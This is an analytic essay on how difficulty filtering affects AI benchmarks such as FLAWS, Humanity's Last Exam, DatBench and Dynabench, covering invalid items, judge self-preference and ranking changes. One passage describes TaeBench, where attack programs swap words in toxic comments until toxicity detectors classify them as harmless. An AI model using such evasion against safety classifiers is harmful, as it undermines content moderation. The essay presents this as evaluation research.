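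If Llama 2 models did unusually well on those 1,576 questions, the review could have hurt their descendants in the same way as the filter. But the filter is the more likely cause, because a panel with four Llama 2 votes would be expected to single out that family, and there is no obvious reason why the review would. Only the panel's votes on each question could confirm this, and they are not available.

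*FLAWS* cannot show whether other models of the same family lose points on planted errors, because none of its outside detectors came from OpenAI or Google. Testing another model from each company on both halves would give a first estimate. But developer names are an imperfect guide to which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no public link between the two.

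### One model as writer, filter and judge

In *FLAWS*, the model that writes an error also performs most of the later tasks. When that model later serves as a detector, some of the tasks it performed can raise its score and others can lower it.

| The model's task | How it could bias the model's score on its own errors | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Write the error | It recognises its own style or the kind of mistake it tends to plant | Up |
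| Check that the error is valid | It accepts a change that is not really an error, then flags the same passage as a detector | Up |
| Predict the difficulty and search for the error | Errors in its own blind spots survive | Down |
| List the affected passages | The answer key contains the passages it would choose to quote | Up |
| Judge whether a quoted passage matches | It accepts doubtful matches more readily when the answer is its own | Up |

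Only the filter should lower the model's score. Studies of other tasks give some idea of how large the opposing biases can be.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build a translation benchmark. Each model wrote the texts for its benchmark and scored all three models' translations of them. Xu and colleagues compared each model's rank on its own benchmark with its rank on the other two. On average, every model ranked itself first.

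Scoring the translations with an independent automatic measure as well made it possible to separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of judging the translations. Writing the texts alone improved a model's average rank by 0.09 to 0.24 places out of three. When the model also judged the translations, the improvement was 0.26 to 0.55 places. Each model had a recognisable style, since its texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on different topics.

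That advantage probably overstates what a writer gains in FLAWS. Xu and colleagues deliberately used languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models' texts were repetitive. In FLAWS, the model changes only a few passages in an English paper written by people, so it has less room to show a recognisable style. But it still chooses which claim to attack and how, and it may have habits in those choices too.

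In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated why models do well on questions they write themselves. They had seven models generate tests of mathematics and language understanding. Relative to their performance on human-made benchmarks, models scored higher on their own tests, by an average of about 10 percent of the typical model's score in mathematics and 6 percent in language understanding.

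They then isolated three possible causes:

- **Style.** A model reworded questions written by people and then answered them.
- **Choice of topic.** A model answered its own questions after another model, standing in for human annotators, had reworded them and supplied the correct answers.
- **Wrong answers in the key.** A model supplied the answer key for questions written by people and was then scored against it.

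Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67 percent of the combined effect in mathematics and 80 percent in language understanding. Style accounted for 15 and 9 percent, and choice of topic for the rest. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key often makes the same mistake when taking the test, and the benchmark then scores the wrong answer as correct.

Turning a model's mistakes into test items lowers the scores of that model and of others that share its weaknesses, but including those mistakes in the answer key raises their scores. Kim and colleagues found such inflation when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same developer or family.

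In FLAWS, the writer can introduce mistakes into the key by planting an "error" that is not really wrong. Human readers rejected only a small share of the errors they sampled, so this bias can have less effect than in the tests that Yuan and colleagues studied. The list of affected passages is harder to assess, because there may be several reasonable views of which passages an error affects, and the writer's view is treated as correct.

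### Do judges favour their own family?

The evidence on judging is mixed. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) choose the better of two answers to the same question. A strong family may win under its own judge because its answers are good, so the researchers compared how much support each family's answers got from different judges. All four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. No judge evaluated its own answers, so the extra support went to other models in its family.

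Familiar wording may explain much of the family effect. On average, a judge gave each token in an answer from a model in its own family about twice the probability it gave tokens in an unrelated model's answer. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the family effect fell by 61 percent, though they do not treat that as proof that familiarity causes the preference.

Other studies find smaller or inconsistent effects. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but the Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The paper found no family preference in Llama or Mistral models. Among models that handle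 images as well as text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two judges in FLAWS, had a relatively strong preference for its own output, while GPT-4o had little.

A lenient judge could explain why Gemini did slightly better than expected on its own errors in FLAWS, but so could chance.

The judge in FLAWS only matches passages to the answer key, so its preferences have less effect than they would if it were choosing the better of two answers. The human check of the scoring gives a rough limit on the bias. In six of the seven cases where the annotators disagreed with the automatic scoring, it had credited a detection that they rejected. Two of the ten pairings of writer and detector have a model searching for its own errors, so about 50 of the 253 attempts checked must have been of this kind. If the six false detections were spread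 evenly across all the attempts, they would raise a model's score on its own errors by two or three points. If all six came from those 50 attempts, they would raise it by about 12 points, enough to hide a substantial filter penalty. Xi and colleagues could check which is closer to the truth by sorting their annotated attempts by writer and detector.

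## Are the surviving items harder, or are they flawed?

A filter model can miss an item because the item is hard or because it is flawed. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit. If a planted "error" is not an error, a good detector should not flag it. A difficulty filter counts all of these as misses, so it keeps the flawed items along with the hard ones.

A few broken candidates can therefore take up a large part of the kept set. Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are invalid and never caught by the filter model. The model catches 80 percent of the 950 valid ones, so the kept set has 190 valid items and 50 invalid ones. The invalid share has risen from 5 to 21 percent, and even a perfect detector could score only 79 percent. A better filter model would raise the invalid share further, because it would catch more of the valid items.

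| Valid items the filter model catches | Valid items kept | Invalid items kept | Invalid share | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% | 79% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% | 49% |

In general, let v be the invalid share of the pool, s the share of invalid items that the filter keeps, and m the filter model's detection rate on valid items. Then:

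invalid share of the kept set = v × s / [v × s + (1 − v) × (1 − m)]

The invalid share rises only if s is larger than 1 − m, that is, if the filter model succeeds less often on invalid items than on sound ones. In the example, s is 100 percent and 1 − m is 20 percent. But a model can also succeed on an invalid item, for instance by guessing the option that a faulty key lists as correct. If the filter also removed 80 percent of the invalid items, the invalid share would stay at 5 percent.

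*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of invalid question. Some are ambiguous, some have a wrong answer key, and some have a correct key but a faulty grading program, which might reject "$4.00" because the key has "4". Grading faults are easy to overlook because the question and key both look fine. The researchers reviewed 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found that about 30 were invalid. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work attributes 93 percent of those to grading. A difficulty filter that relies on such a program will keep easy questions that the filter model answered correctly but the program marked wrong.

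### Low agreement between annotators

Phang and colleagues also looked at how well people agreed on the items that each of their 18 filter models left. Each SNLI and MNLI item had labels from five crowd workers, and an item was in the dataset only if at least three had chosen the same label. The stronger the filter model, the less the workers agreed on the items it left. Agreement on the items removed in the first round was high for every filter model.

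Phang and colleagues could not tell why agreement was low. The items may be ambiguous, mislabeled, or hard enough that careless people get them wrong. Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88 to 78 percent after filtering, which any of these could explain.

Readers can disagree about an answer without either being wrong. Suppose the premise is that a man is standing on a stage with a guitar and the hypothesis is that he is a musician. One reader will call the hypothesis true, and another will say that the premise leaves it open. Phang and colleagues cite two studies that found this kind of disagreement in inference data. Stanford AI Lab reports that some reasoning questions in ThaiExam, a set of Thai exam questions, depend on cultural norms and have no single correct answer.

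Accuracy is a poor measure for these items because it treats the majority's label as the only right one. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels and scoring models on how well they predict the full distribution of human answers. Suppose 60 percent of people choose "open" and 40 percent choose "true", and three models give these probabilities:

| Model | Open | True | Scored by accuracy | Squared distance from the human answers |
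|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | Right | 0 |
| B | 100% | 0% | Right | 0.32 |
| C | 45% | 55% | Wrong | 0.045 |

(The last column adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares, so lower is better.)

Accuracy ranks B above C, but the distance measure ranks C above B because C's answer is much closer to what people think. However, five labels per item are too few for distance scoring. If the true share is 60 percent, a sample of five people has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a sample of 100. A builder would need many more labels for the items on which people disagree.

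### Toxic text that is no longer toxic

Making a test item for a toxicity detector harder can also make it invalid. Researchers test these detectors with programs that take a toxic comment and swap words or characters until the detector classifies it as harmless. The program is supposed to preserve the meaning, but it can get the same result by removing the insult. One program turned a complaint that "incompetent idiots" run Seattle into a remark about "capable geeks". The detector is right to classify the new comment as harmless, yet the attack counts as a success.

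Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, ran 25 versions of such attacks against three detectors and collected 936,742 altered texts. They then removed duplicates and texts that were ungrammatical, unnaturally worded or no longer toxic. After each step, people judged a random sample of 200 texts.

| Step | Texts left | Removed in this step | Toxic, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
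| Altered texts | 936,742 | – | 88.5% |
| Remove duplicates | 475,248 | 49% | 88.8% |
| Check grammar | 425,048 | 11% | 88.7% |
| Check naturalness | 401,782 | 5% | 88.0% |
| Check toxicity | 264,672 | 34% | 94.2% |

The final set has only 28 percent of the original texts, mainly because nearly half of the originals were duplicates. About 11 percent of the altered texts were no longer toxic, which is a better estimate of how many texts were invalid.

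The toxicity check shows how hard it is to remove invalid items without losing valid ones. It kept a text only if two models, a version of Mistral-7B and a RoBERTa classifier, both judged it toxic. Human judgments of small samples suggest that about 12 percent of the texts, or roughly 48,000, were non-toxic before the check, and that about 15,000 of those remained afterwards. The check therefore removed about 33,000 non-toxic texts, but it removed 137,000 texts in total, so around three quarters of the discarded texts were toxic. Sampling error alone is unlikely to bring that share below half. Some of the discarded texts were probably among the most useful, because a toxic text that fools both checking models may well fool other detectors.

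About 6 percent of the final texts are still non-toxic. This hardly matters for a detector such as Llama Guard, which missed 77 percent of the texts based on Wikipedia comments. NeMo Guardrails missed only 9 percent, so a much larger share of its apparent misses could be correct decisions.

### Questions that every model fails

When DatologyAI built DatBench, a suite of tests for models that handle both images and text, it suspected a question of being flawed if every model got it wrong. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026) describes how the company ran 27 fairly small models on 33 existing datasets and set aside the questions that all of them failed. GPT-5.2 then reviewed each of these questions along with its official answer. DatologyAI discarded the question if GPT-5.2 judged it ambiguous, mislabelled, or impossible to answer because the image was too coarse.

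This removed 17.2 percent of ChartQA Pro, a set of questions about charts, and 24.3 percent of MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. It removed 42 percent of the spatial reasoning category, mostly because of poor image resolution, but less than 1 percent of two other categories, so the problem varies greatly with the source of the questions.

GPT-5.2 received only the questions that every model failed, so the flawed share of those questions must be higher than the flawed share of the whole dataset. If every model had failed the same 40 percent of ChartQA Pro, for example, 43 percent of those questions would be flawed. A builder who kept only the questions that every model fails would end up with this same group.

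The figures depend on GPT-5.2's judgement. DatologyAI acknowledges that the model may sometimes mistake specialised but valid reasoning for a defect, and chose to lose some good questions to remove bad ones. Some of the questions that every model got wrong did pass the check, and DatologyAI reserved up to a fifth of each DatBench subset for them so that the benchmark would still be hard for future models.

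When some models solve an item and others don't, the pattern of successes can help separate hard items from flawed ones. Strong models should solve a hard but valid item more often than weak models. If the answer key is wrong, that relationship may disappear or reverse. Truong and colleagues used this idea to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84 percent of the questions they reviewed. But an item that every model fails has no such pattern, so a filter that keeps only those items removes evidence that would help find the flawed ones. The builder then has to consult experts or wait for models that can solve some of the items.

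### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* accepted an exact-answer question only if every model on its panel failed it, the same criterion DatBench's builders used to identify suspect items. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of part of the exam, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong* (FutureHouse, 2025). It used one of its agents and outside experts to compare the official answers with published research. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the audit covered 321 text-only questions. It found that the literature directly contradicted about 30 percent of the answers and supported about 50 percent, while the other 20 percent or so depended on interpretation.

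The exam's organisers replied in a revised version of their paper. Their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The figure rose to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. Both sides found a substantial problem, and much of their dispute is about how many experts have to object before a question counts as wrong.

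The way the organisers collected questions made such mistakes likely. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026) describe, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors had to stump the models to be eligible. A contributor whose answer key is wrong may stump them by accident and stop revising. Human reviewers were supposed to catch these errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

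The initial error rate need not have been high, because only about 19 percent of the contributors' attempts stumped the models. If every attempt with a wrong answer key passed the model filter, and the human reviewers then rejected sound and flawed questions at the same rate, about 3 percent of the original attempts would have to be flawed for 18 percent of the final questions to be flawed, and about 5 percent for 29 percent. If the reviewers caught flawed questions more often than they rejected sound ones, the initial rate was higher.

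In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) had experts check every question in the exam, along with its answer and written explanation, using repeated attempts by several models as further evidence. They approved 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so more of the original exam was usable than the 27 percent approved unchanged.

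The effect on scores gives a better idea of how many revisions mattered. On text-only questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues corrected, GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points, from 14.4 to 52.5 percent. On the full text-only exam it rose by 10 points. If its score on the other questions did not change, the corrected ones must make up about 26 percent of the exam. The same calculation for the other six models with published scores gives between 24 and 29 percent. (That is not quite the share of wrong answers, because some corrections fixed unclear notation in the question.)

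One corrected question concerned speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up text generation in which one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the second model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The official answer was that it would sometimes reject one, because of tiny numerical differences in how the hardware runs the two models. In theory it would always accept, so a model taking the test that understood the algorithm would have given that answer and been marked wrong.

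GPT-5.2 originally scored 14 percent on the questions that needed correcting, compared with about 40 percent on the rest of the exam. After correction it scored 52 percent on them, so they were, if anything, easier than the rest. The flaws had apparently made them look hard. If a builder filtered the original exam again by removing everything GPT-5.2 got right, the share of flawed questions would rise from 26 to about 33 percent.

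These gains may be somewhat too large. Zhai and colleagues used disagreement between models and the official answer as evidence of a flaw, and models also suggested some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but a question was probably more likely to get a new answer if models already favoured that answer.

Correcting the exam raised all seven models' scores by 8 to 12 points but hardly changed their order. But Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after a revision. The best models solve nearly all the valid questions in GSM8K, so the invalid ones can decide the ranking. Flawed items will likewise make up a growing share of models' remaining failures as they improve on a filtered benchmark.

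### Planted errors that hold up better

The errors in *FLAWS* seem much sounder than the answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Graduate-level researchers in machine learning checked 59 errors by each model in the same 59 papers. They judged 57 of GPT 5's errors (97 percent) and 53 of Gemini's (90 percent) to be valid. The invalid ones restated an assumption, reworded a simplification or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had.

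If filtering concentrated invalid errors as in the opening example, GPT 5's half should have a much larger share of them than Gemini's. Only 7 percent of the errors GPT 5 wrote got through both difficulty stages, compared with 39 percent of Gemini's. Suppose that 4 percent of each model's original errors were invalid and that all of these got through. The invalid share would then be about 10 percent for Gemini, which is what the annotators found, but about 57 percent for GPT 5. The annotators found 3 percent for GPT 5, and allowing for the small sample, the true figure is unlikely to be above 12 percent.

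GPT 5 may have written very few invalid errors, or invalid errors may be easier to filter out in FLAWS than in an exam. If GPT 5 alters a sentence so that it sounds odd but isn't wrong, a model may still quote it in the search, and the filter will discard the error regardless of why the model quoted it. In an exam, a question with a wrong answer key tends to survive the filter, because a model that reasons correctly will usually fail to match the key.

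The check has limits. Nobody reported judging a sample of the discarded errors, so the invalid share before filtering is unknown. The results also depend on the annotators' standard. In a closer check of 29 papers, chosen at random from the 59, two annotators judged each error and found all 29 of Gemini's errors valid. If both checks used the same standard, all six of Gemini's invalid errors would have to be in the other 30 papers, which would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The closer check may therefore have used a more lenient standard.

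A stricter question gave a very different result in SPECS, a benchmark of planted errors from the team behind an AI reviewing trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 plant 783 errors in 120 published papers. They accepted an error if the edit matched the source text and the paper still compiled, and they describe no difficulty filter. Two reviewers then judged whether each of 35 of these errors was a valid scientific error that a peer review should mention.

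| Type of error | Errors checked | Valid and worth raising, according to both reviewers | Found by the AI reviewing system (all 783 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 7 | 6 | 76% |
| Story (the paper's problem and main argument) | 6 | 5 | 67% |
| Evaluations | 8 | 5 | 75% |
| Presentation | 7 | 3 | 57% |
| Significance | 7 | 3 | 45% |
| All | 35 | 22 | 64% |

The reviewers agreed that 22 of the 35 errors (63 percent) met this standard, considered nine too minor to mention, and disagreed about the other four. This lower figure does not show that the filter made the errors in FLAWS sounder, because the FLAWS annotators judged only whether an error was valid, not whether a reviewer should raise it, and FLAWS has no presentation errors. The SPECS reviewers accepted six of the seven correctness errors, the type most similar to those in FLAWS.

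SPECS suggests another way a difficulty filter could lower quality. The AI system found presentation and significance errors least often, and the reviewers were also least likely to consider these types worth raising. If Biswas and colleagues had removed every error the system found, these two types would have grown from 42 to 57 percent of the benchmark. Based on the reviewers' verdicts for each type, the share of errors worth raising would have fallen from 63 to about 58 percent. This estimate is rough because it depends on only six to eight checked errors per type. It also assumes that the system was no better at finding important errors than minor ones of the same type. If it was better, the filter would leave an even larger share of minor errors.

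## What does a score on the kept set say about real use?

A score on the kept set is a success rate on the items that the filter model missed. A model's success rate on all the candidate items may be much higher. In *FLAWS*, GPT 5 found 39.1 percent of the planted errors when it could list ten passages, but the two models that wrote the errors had already discarded those they found or expected to be easy.

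GPT 5 discarded 93 percent of its own errors as too easy, and found 30.9 percent of those that reached the benchmark in the final test. Nobody ran that test on the discarded errors, so GPT 5's detection rate on the whole pool could in principle be anywhere from 2 to 95 percent. The filter discarded 57 percent of Gemini's errors, which gives a range of 19 to 76 percent. The discarded errors were probably easier on average, so the rates on the whole pool are likely well above the published ones, but the benchmark can't show by how much.

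Detectors score higher on some benchmarks without a difficulty filter. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and accepted any error that passed a mechanical check. Their best system found 81 percent of the errors in the machine-learning papers. It used GPT-5.5, a newer model than any in FLAWS, and some of the errors were as simple as a typo, so the missing filter explains only part of the gap with FLAWS.

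### How discarded items can change a ranking

People mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and a ranking could stay the same even if filtering lowered every score. Xi and colleagues rely on this when they recommend GPT 5 for immediate use in peer review. Whether GPT 5 is also the best at finding errors in general depends partly on how well each model finds the errors that filtering discarded.

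Li gives the exact relationship. Let W be the share of items that the filter discards, and let each D be one model's average score minus another's on the same items. Then:

D<sub>all</sub> = (1 − W) × D<sub>kept</sub> + W × D<sub>discarded</sub>

Suppose a builder plants 1,000 errors and discards 800 of them, so W is 0.8. Two detectors get these results:

| | 200 kept errors | 800 discarded errors | All 1,000 errors |
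|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 40% | 70% | 64% |
| Detector B | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| A's lead in points | +10 | −10 | −6 |

A scores 10 points higher on the benchmark, but B finds 60 more errors overall. B would still find more overall with a smaller lead on the discarded errors, as long as that lead exceeded D<sub>kept</sub> × (1 − W) / W, which is 10 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 2.5 points.

When a filter discards more items, a model that trails on the kept set needs a smaller lead on the discarded ones to be better overall. On GPT 5's half of FLAWS, DeepSeek Reasoner beat Grok 4 by 9.1 points. Since the filter discarded 93 percent of the errors, Grok 4 would be the better detector overall if it led by 0.7 points on the discarded ones.

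Researchers can rarely check for such reversals because they have no results on the discarded items. Li could do so for WN18RR, a benchmark in which models predict missing links between word senses. Its builders had left out many word senses without using a filter model, but WordNet, the source database, still contains them. When Li added them as possible answers, one of 15 pairs of models changed order. Measured by the probability that a model ranks the right answer above a random wrong one, DistMult led ConvE by 0.006 on the benchmark's own word senses but trailed it by 0.010 on the full set. The reversal disappeared under another common measure, and also when Li reweighted the added word senses to be as common in the training data as the original ones.

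### The dispute over coverage

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) say they think a benchmark should test the full range of skills a task requires, so that a clear improvement on it carries over to any other reasonable test of the same task. They object to filtering because it can remove nearly all the items that test a skill the filter model has mastered, even if the task still requires it. A later model that lacks that skill then loses few or no points.

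GPT 5's implementation errors in FLAWS may be an example. The filter removed nearly all of them. A detector that missed every implementation error would lose at most 6 points on GPT 5's half of the benchmark, but up to 24 on the unfiltered errors.

Bowman and Dahl also worry about incentives. A developer can top a filtered benchmark with a model that makes fewer mistakes than the filter model. A model that makes just as many mistakes, but different ones, can also come top, because filtering has removed the items that would expose them. They suggest that a developer could even try to build such a model deliberately, by avoiding the filter model's training data.

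They accept that filtering can remove items that are easy only because of a shortcut, but they would rather have larger and better-annotated benchmarks, which are expensive. They say that detecting an improvement from 98 to 98.1 percent takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80 to 81 percent. They estimate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, even with optimistic assumptions about how fast people work.

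The main defence of adversarial benchmarks comes from Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) in *Dynabench*, which describes a platform where people write items to fool current models and each round begins with stronger models. Kiela and colleagues argue that the worst case matters more than the average case when a model will deal with people in critical settings. Models with superhuman benchmark scores still failed on simple examples, and ordinary test sets did not reveal these failures. On Dynabench's first four tasks, 33 to 44 percent of the items people wrote fooled the model and passed a human check. These tasks included judging whether a text is positive or negative, which some researchers considered solved.

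Kiela and colleagues also report that, after four rounds of work on hate speech, their final model scored 94 percent on HateCheck, a diagnostic test from outside the platform, and beat the models HateCheck's developers had tested. This is evidence that the weaknesses people found were not just quirks of one model, though it has more to do with the value of adversarial items for training models than for ranking them.

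The two sides disagree less about testing than they seem to. Kiela and colleagues concede that adversarial items may be unnatural and too dependent on the model that people were trying to fool. They recommend testing on every past round, on good static test sets, and ideally on natural data too. Bowman and Dahl would allow occasional contests, alongside a conventional benchmark, that compare how hard it is to find valid items each system gets wrong.

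The defence is weaker for a kept set that is never updated. Such a set reflects the weaknesses of an old filter model, and the items a new model handles worst may have been discarded. FLAWS is currently a fixed set, although Xi and colleagues point out that their automatic pipeline could keep extending it, given enough resources. Dynabench's argument also depends on people looking for the new model's weaknesses, and rerunning a fixed benchmark involves no such search.

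### Do rankings change in practice?

Phang and colleagues found unstable rankings with their 18 filter models, which seems to support the critics. The order changed most on the two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI. On the two multiple-choice datasets, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied.

Phang and colleagues offer two explanations. Filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or a strong filter may leave so many unsolvable items that the models mostly guess and their order comes down to chance. The pattern across datasets fits the second, because strong filters pushed scores close to the guessing floor on SNLI and MNLI but left most scores far above it on the other two datasets. On SNLI and MNLI, all 18 models scored within about ten points of one another, so models next to each other in the ranking were about 0.6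 points apart on average. On a kept set of 1,000 items, a score of 40 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so much of the ranking would be noise.

Li's results for newer benchmarks support the same conclusion. The table shows how many pairs of models swapped order in the rankings between the full pool and the kept items, and how many swaps to expect from random subsets of the same size.

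| Kept set | Pairs of models | Pairs that changed places | Changes in random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |
| MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro, 75 models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| The same questions, only the 35 models scoring at least 30% on them | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |

None of these changes was large enough to count as an established reversal after Li allowed for the number of comparisons. The 935 changes on BigCodeBench-Hard are also within the range for random subsets, though near the top. The benchmark has only 148 tasks, which is probably too few to detect a moderate reversal, so this result rules out only large effects.

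On MMLU, the filtered questions clearly reordered more pairs of models than random subsets did, but most of these changes involved weak models. The 31 models that scored below 40 percent on all the questions scored between 24.2 and 27.3 percent on the kept ones, where guessing would give 25 percent. Among the 35 stronger models, the filtered questions reordered no more pairs than random subsets did. Li chose the 30 percent cutoff after seeing the results, which weakens this evidence a little. Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain all the changes. Among 1,191 pairs of models unrelated to the filter models, 113 changed order on the kept questions, compared with 46 to 63 on random sets with a similar mix of subjects, difficulty and correct answer letters.

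MMLU is also a mild test of whether filtering changes rankings, because the kept set has about half of the original questions. At W = 0.5, two models swap ranks only if the one behind on the kept questions leads by a larger margin on the discarded ones. FLAWS discarded a much larger share of GPT 5's errors, so a smaller lead on the discarded errors could reverse two models in its ranking.

The most direct evidence on planted errors comes from Zubeldia and colleagues, who made some errors subtle, some clear and some blatant. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. Most of the twelve systems found more errors as severity increased, but the systems ranked in essentially the same order at every level. If that holds elsewhere, removing the blatant errors would lower the scores without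 changing the ranking much. But Zubeldia and colleagues defined severity by the kind of change they requested, and a filter model might sort the errors differently.

The mix of error types could matter more. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 and the coding agent Claude Code, both with detailed instructions, found 61.3 and 61.0 percent of the errors. Numerical errors were the easiest type for both, and Claude Code found more of them because it could run calculations. Without the numerical errors, the scores would be about 55 percent for GPT-5.5 and 51 percent for Claude Code. That gap could be chance, since only about 130 errors would remain, but it shows how a filter that removes one type of error can separate two systems with nearly equal scores. In FLAWS, Xi and colleagues found that the ranking stayed fairly consistent across error types, so a large effect of this sort is less likely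 there.

### Scores at each difficulty level

A single average doesn't show how much of a low score comes from hard items. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, propose reporting a model's accuracy separately at each level of difficulty. They measure an item's difficulty by how often a population of other models gets it wrong. These models must predate the adversarial changes to the benchmark, or the measure would depend on the filtering.

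If p(h) is the share of items at difficulty level h and R(h) is the model's accuracy at that level, its overall score is:

score = Σ p(h) × R(h)

A filter changes p(h), but it need not change R(h). Anyone who knows the original shares can put them back into the formula. Here is an invented detector on a filtered benchmark:

| Difficulty | Share of all errors | Share of kept set | Errors the detector finds |
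|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The detector scores 36 percent on the kept set (9 + 15 + 12) and 64 percent with the original shares (45 + 15 + 4).

This works only if the kept items at each difficulty level are representative of all the original items at that level. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on three image collections by adding extra hard images and sometimes removing easy ones. They estimated each network's accuracy on the original mix and compared it with the measured accuracy. In the 12 comparisons where they had not changed the balance of image classes, the estimate was always within 0.8 points of the measured accuracy. On one collection, CIFAR10, a network scored 69.1 percent on the harder set. Its estimated accuracy on the original mix was 76.4 percent, and its measured accuracy was 76.7 percent.

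Taking equal numbers of hard images from each class instead made the method less reliable. For one network that classified pictures of clothing, the estimated score was 78.8 percent and the measured score was 75.0 percent. The rebalancing had changed which images made up each difficulty level.

A difficulty filter can break the same condition. Suppose the medium level contains equal numbers of proof errors and implementation errors, and the filter model is good at finding implementation errors. The medium errors that survive will mostly be proof errors, and a detector's success on them may differ from its success on medium errors in general. A more basic problem arises when a strict filter removes every item at the easiest levels. R(h) is then unknown for those levels, and reweighting can't recover it. A score for all the errors planted for FLAWS would therefore require running the detectors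 on at least some of the discarded ones.

### Planted errors and natural errors

Even a perfect estimate for all the planted errors would not be an estimate for the errors scientists actually make. Litvak considers this the most important limitation of his benchmark. His planted errors may differ in kind from natural ones, and nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. He drew evenly from his categories, so a type that is rare in practice counts as much as a common one.

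Litvak would ideally weight each type of error by how often it occurs in a random sample of papers, but experts would have to find and classify the errors. He also considers estimating these frequencies from what review systems find. If the systems catch only 10 percent of the planted errors of some type, one could multiply the number they find in real papers by ten. This fails for any type that no system catches, because there is nothing to multiply. A difficulty filter takes a benchmark further from natural frequencies, because each type's share then depends on how well the filter model detects it.

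Natural errors also seem less serious than those in FLAWS, each of which is meant to undermine one of a paper's main claims. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on 60 published AI papers and examined all 316 mistakes the checker reported. The researchers confirmed 263, or more than four per paper, but considered only 86 of those substantive. To measure how many mistakes the checker misses, they planted 90, and it found 60 percent of them. That rate may not apply to natural mistakes.

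### False alarms

Every paper in FLAWS contains a planted error, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a detector flags a sound paper. It also doesn't penalize wrong guesses within the limit of ten passages. GPT 5 found almost twice as many planted errors as Gemini (39.1 percent against 19.8), but listed more than twice as many passages per paper. Both models found about five planted errors for every 100 passages they listed. Some of the other passages may contain real mistakes from the original papers, but nobody checked them.

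The ranking depends on how many passages a reader is willing to check. DeepSeek Reasoner comes second when ten passages count and fourth when only one does, so Xi and colleagues prefer Grok 4 to DeepSeek when reviewers have little time.

False alarms matter most when serious errors are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 submitted papers, 50 contain a serious error. Detector A catches 40 percent of these 50 papers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones, while detector B catches 30 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent.

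| | Flawed papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Share of flagged papers with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| Detector B | 15 | about 10 | about 61% |

A benchmark that contains only flawed papers would rank A first. An editor with time to check 30 papers would probably prefer B.

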